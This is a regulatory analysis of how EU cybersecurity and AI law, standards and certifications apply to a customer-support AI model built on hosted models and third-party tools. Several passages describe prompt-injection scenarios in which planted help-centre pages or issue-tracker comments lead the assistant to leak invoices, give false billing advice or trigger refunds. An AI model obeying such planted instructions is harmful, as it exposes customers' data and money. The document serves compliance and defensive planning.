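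Products must also reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A strict reading could rule out any application built on a language model, since prompt injection is well known and has no complete fix. The company's best answer is that a vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker can use it effectively under practical conditions, and that its host stops private data from reaching strangers. That answer works for stolen invoices but is weaker for false billing advice, which the host can't block. Orrick notes that a manufacturer that can't reduce a risk enough may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. One of the largest open questions in applying the CRA to AI is how much remaining risk from prompt injection is acceptable.

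The company must take care when it chooses components. It might look at a component's update history, search public vulnerability databases, check for the EU's CE mark or run extra tests. A database search would miss flaws without a CVE identifier, such as those in the abandoned MCP servers.

If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix the problem in its own product and tell whoever maintains the component. If it has written a fix, it must share that too. Addleshaw Goddard says this duty to report doesn't apply if the maintainer already knows about the vulnerability or no longer exists, so the company must deal with vulnerabilities in an abandoned server on its own.

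The CRA also requires a software bill of materials covering at least the "top-level dependencies", the components the product uses directly. That minimum would leave out a library that an MCP server loads, as well as the help-centre pages, the system prompt and the rule that keeps email off while the tracker is on. The company doesn't have to publish the list, but the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the CRA can ask for it.

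The support period, during which the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities, is at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. Hosted models don't last that long. If each snapshot lasted one year, as in the example inventory, the company would need five models in succession to cover five years. The manufacturer must also keep each security update available for at least ten years. This is simple when the update is a file, but it may be impossible when the update is a switch to a hosted model that the provider later retires.

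The instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. If a server became dangerous when used with a file-writing tool, its manufacturer would have to warn users. The public records for the Git and Filesystem servers contain no such warning.

### Reporting an attack

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before the rest of the CRA takes effect. It covers a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. For example, a student who makes the assistant leak data from their own test account and reports it in good faith doesn't trigger the duty.

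The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that this means having a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. Consider the malicious help-centre page from the previous example, and suppose it had reached an installed product covered by the CRA. An engineer noticed failed webhook calls on 8 October. If the logs confirmed at 15:00 that day that an attacker had stolen billing details, the deadlines would be:

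| Deadline | What the company must send |
|---|---|
| 15:00 on 9 October | An early warning, with the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 15:00 on 11 October, a Sunday | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the company and its users can do |
| 22 October | A final report on the severity, the impact, the repair and anything known about the attacker |

The company would send these through one platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA. It must also tell affected users.

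Under the regulation, the final report is due within 14 days after a corrective "or mitigating" measure becomes available. ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions only a corrective measure, such as a patch, which makes the deadline easy to misread. Switching off the webhook on 8 October arguably counts as mitigation, so the report could be due long before the permanent repair is ready.

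If an attacker exploits a flaw in a bought component, the company has to report it only if the attack happened in its own product. Fines for breaching the CRA can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The CRA doesn't cover an assistant that people use only in a browser, but EU data protection law does, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting many breaches of personal data.

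### When a change makes a new product

Under the CRA, a "substantial modification" is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The modified version counts as a new product and needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements.

For most software, the manufacturer can do this assessment itself and declare the result on its own responsibility. The CRA sets stricter procedures for listed categories such as password managers, firewalls and general-purpose assistants for smart homes. A customer-support assistant isn't on the list, and including a listed component doesn't by itself put the whole product on it. For a new assessment, the company would therefore usually have to do more testing and paperwork, but it wouldn't need an outside laboratory.

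Orrick points out that manufacturers needn't repeat tests for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This saves less work for the assistant than for ordinary software, because a new model could change almost any answer.

A security update that reduces risk and keeps the same purpose is normally not a substantial modification. The final guidance makes an exception for updates that bring new or increased risks the manufacturer did not foresee, for example by materially altering data flows or adding an interface that outsiders can reach.

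Under the CRA's introductory recitals and the guidance, a change foreseen in the first risk assessment is not substantial. The company therefore has a reason to describe likely changes in that assessment, much as a medical device maker does in a predetermined change control plan. But the protection is uncertain, because the CRA's binding definition doesn't mention whether a change was foreseen.

According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, products already on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the Act's main rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Orrick interprets the guidance to mean that, even then, the company does not have to bring the whole product into compliance.

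### The AI Act

The AI Act's security rules for applications cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. Software that explains invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it would probably be high-risk if a bank used it to judge its customers' creditworthiness.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but a planted comment fits the general description. The system's provider is responsible for meeting these requirements. For the bank's loan software, the provider would usually be the company that put the system on the market,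 not the maker of the underlying model.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider predetermined the changes and documented them in the initial assessment. Swapping one hosted snapshot for another, the assistant's most common large change, isn't obviously "continuing to learn", so the exception may not cover it. The provider may also be able to avoid a new assessment under the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which, unlike the CRA's, includes only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. A swap would have a good chance of falling outside that definition if the plan named the permitted kinds of model, the tests and the pass marks, but probably not if the plan said only "we may change the model".

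The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Following a draft therefore gives no such protection. Delays to the standards were one reason for postponing the dates when the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems take effect.

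A high-risk system that meets the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided its CRA declaration demonstrates the required level of protection. The risk assessment must then include AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. The provider must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

### Voluntary standards and a private certificate

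None of these instruments is compulsory for the support company, although a customer could require one in a contract:

| Instrument | What it covers | Vulnerabilities | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Publish a disclosure policy and supply security updates where possible | Test a major update as if it were a new version |
| NIST control overlays | An organisation's AI systems | Scan for flaws and correct them | Analyse the security effects before making the change |
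| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Assess and treat risks, and correct failures | Assess the risks again if the change is significant |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Have outsiders attack the agent | Retest at least every three months |

ETSI, a European standards body, first published its baseline as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. It divides the work between developers and the operators who run a system. The support company would benefit directly from its recommendation that developers help operators prepare for model changes, for example by offering early access and versioned interfaces. But the standard is not harmonised under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of compliance.

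NIST's overlays adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST has been developing them one use at a time. In early 2026 it asked the public for evidence on agent security and started work on standards for agents. A company can apply the catalogue's existing controls for change analysis and flaw repair without waiting for the overlays.

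An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how an organisation manages AI. Certification usually runs for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A certified company could still release an assistant that leaks invoices, because the auditor checks whether the company assesses risks and acts on them, but doesn't test each release by attacking it.

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying the assistant itself. It was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm that also arranges insurance for AI agents. The certificate lasts a year and requires technical tests at least every quarter. At the earlier estimate of 207 component changes a year, about 52 would occur between quarterly tests, so the company running the assistant still needs to do its own tests after each change.

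The company seeking the certificate pays the assessor, which creates the same temptation to keep a client happy that financial auditors face. Insurance gives the scheme some reason to be strict, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. A buyer should still ask which tools the assessor tested, how many attempts it made and what failures it found, because the certificate doesn't include this information.

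### Why an audit of the model's developer isn't enough

From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A provider that passes its audit may advertise the result, and the support company may be tempted to cite it to customers as evidence that the assistant is secure.

Laws of this type mainly concern how a developer manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An audit of the developer's safety procedures doesn't cover the support company's billing tool, session rule or help-centre pages. The developer could follow all those procedures and an attacker could still use a comment on a public issue tracker to extract invoices through another company's application. The audit is nevertheless useful evidence when choosing a provider.

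### Two changes to the assistant

Suppose the company wants to adopt a new model snapshot that the provider says is better at resisting planted instructions. In the same month, the product team proposes a tool that issues refunds of up to €100 without human approval.

| | New model snapshot | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| CRA, for the installed product | Usually not substantial, if tests find no new risk | Probably substantial |
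| AI Act | No new assessment, because the assistant isn't high-risk | The same, unless the new use is on the high-risk list |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | New security tests if the update is major | New security tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | New risk assessment if the change is significant | New risk assessment |
| AIUC-1 | Include it in the next quarterly test | Ask the assessor before launch whether the certificate covers it |

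The snapshot could count as a substantial change even if the provider describes it as a security update. Suppose tests show that the success rate of attacks through tool outputs has fallen from 8 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions has risen from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. If an outside firm runs several of the tools, the increase could matter more than the decrease, and the company might have to treat the update as substantial. It should record both results and its reasoning in the technical documentation, which it must keep up to date in any case.

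The refund tool changes the product's purpose, because an assistant that used to explain charges can now issue refunds. An attacker could try to trigger a refund by planting a comment. The tool also creates a new data flow to the payment system. The company would need to test the refund limit, the permissions and each permitted combination with the other tools, then make a new declaration.

The company could try to avoid this by describing refunds in the original purpose and risk assessment, and shipping the refund tool switched off. Turning it on later would then be a foreseen change. This seems reasonable if the company tested the assistant with the tool on. Listing "any future tool" as a foreseen change would be too vague, because nobody can assess the risks of a tool that doesn't exist.

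### Where responsibility falls

The CRA places most of the responsibility on the integrator, here the support company. A reseller that adds the refund tool and markets the result can also become a manufacturer. The reseller's duties cover only the modified part if the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product, but that would be hard to argue for a refund tool, because it shares the model's input with every other tool.

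A firm that sells an MCP server for others to install is its manufacturer under the CRA. A volunteer who publishes one for free and makes no money from it in other ways generally is not. A firm that only runs a server remotely may also be outside the CRA, unless its server counts as part of someone else's product. The support company might therefore depend on 12 tools, only a few of which come from makers with legal duties under the CRA.

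The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. If a model poses systemic risks, its provider must also assess those risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. These duties do not make the provider responsible for the tools that the support company connects.

The CRA requires the company to report a vulnerability in a component to that component's maintainer, but a flaw that comes from combining components may not be in any one of them. The company must still repair its own product, but it may have no duty to warn the three tool makers, whose products other companies are connecting in the same way.

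The other gap arises when the provider alters the model behind a fixed name without announcing it. If this makes the assistant easier to attack, the product has changed even though the company released nothing. The CRA treats whoever carries out a substantial modification as the manufacturer, but the provider doesn't sell the assistant and may not know it exists. The company will probably remain responsible because its name is on the product.

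Contracts can partly fill both gaps. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to review supplier contracts to secure the information and support they need. For the assistant, a useful contract would require the supplier to give notice before changing a model or tool definition, keep a dated snapshot available long enough for testing, and call within hours if it sees an attack. Large model providers may refuse to negotiate such terms with a small customer, which would then have to rely on its own daily checks.
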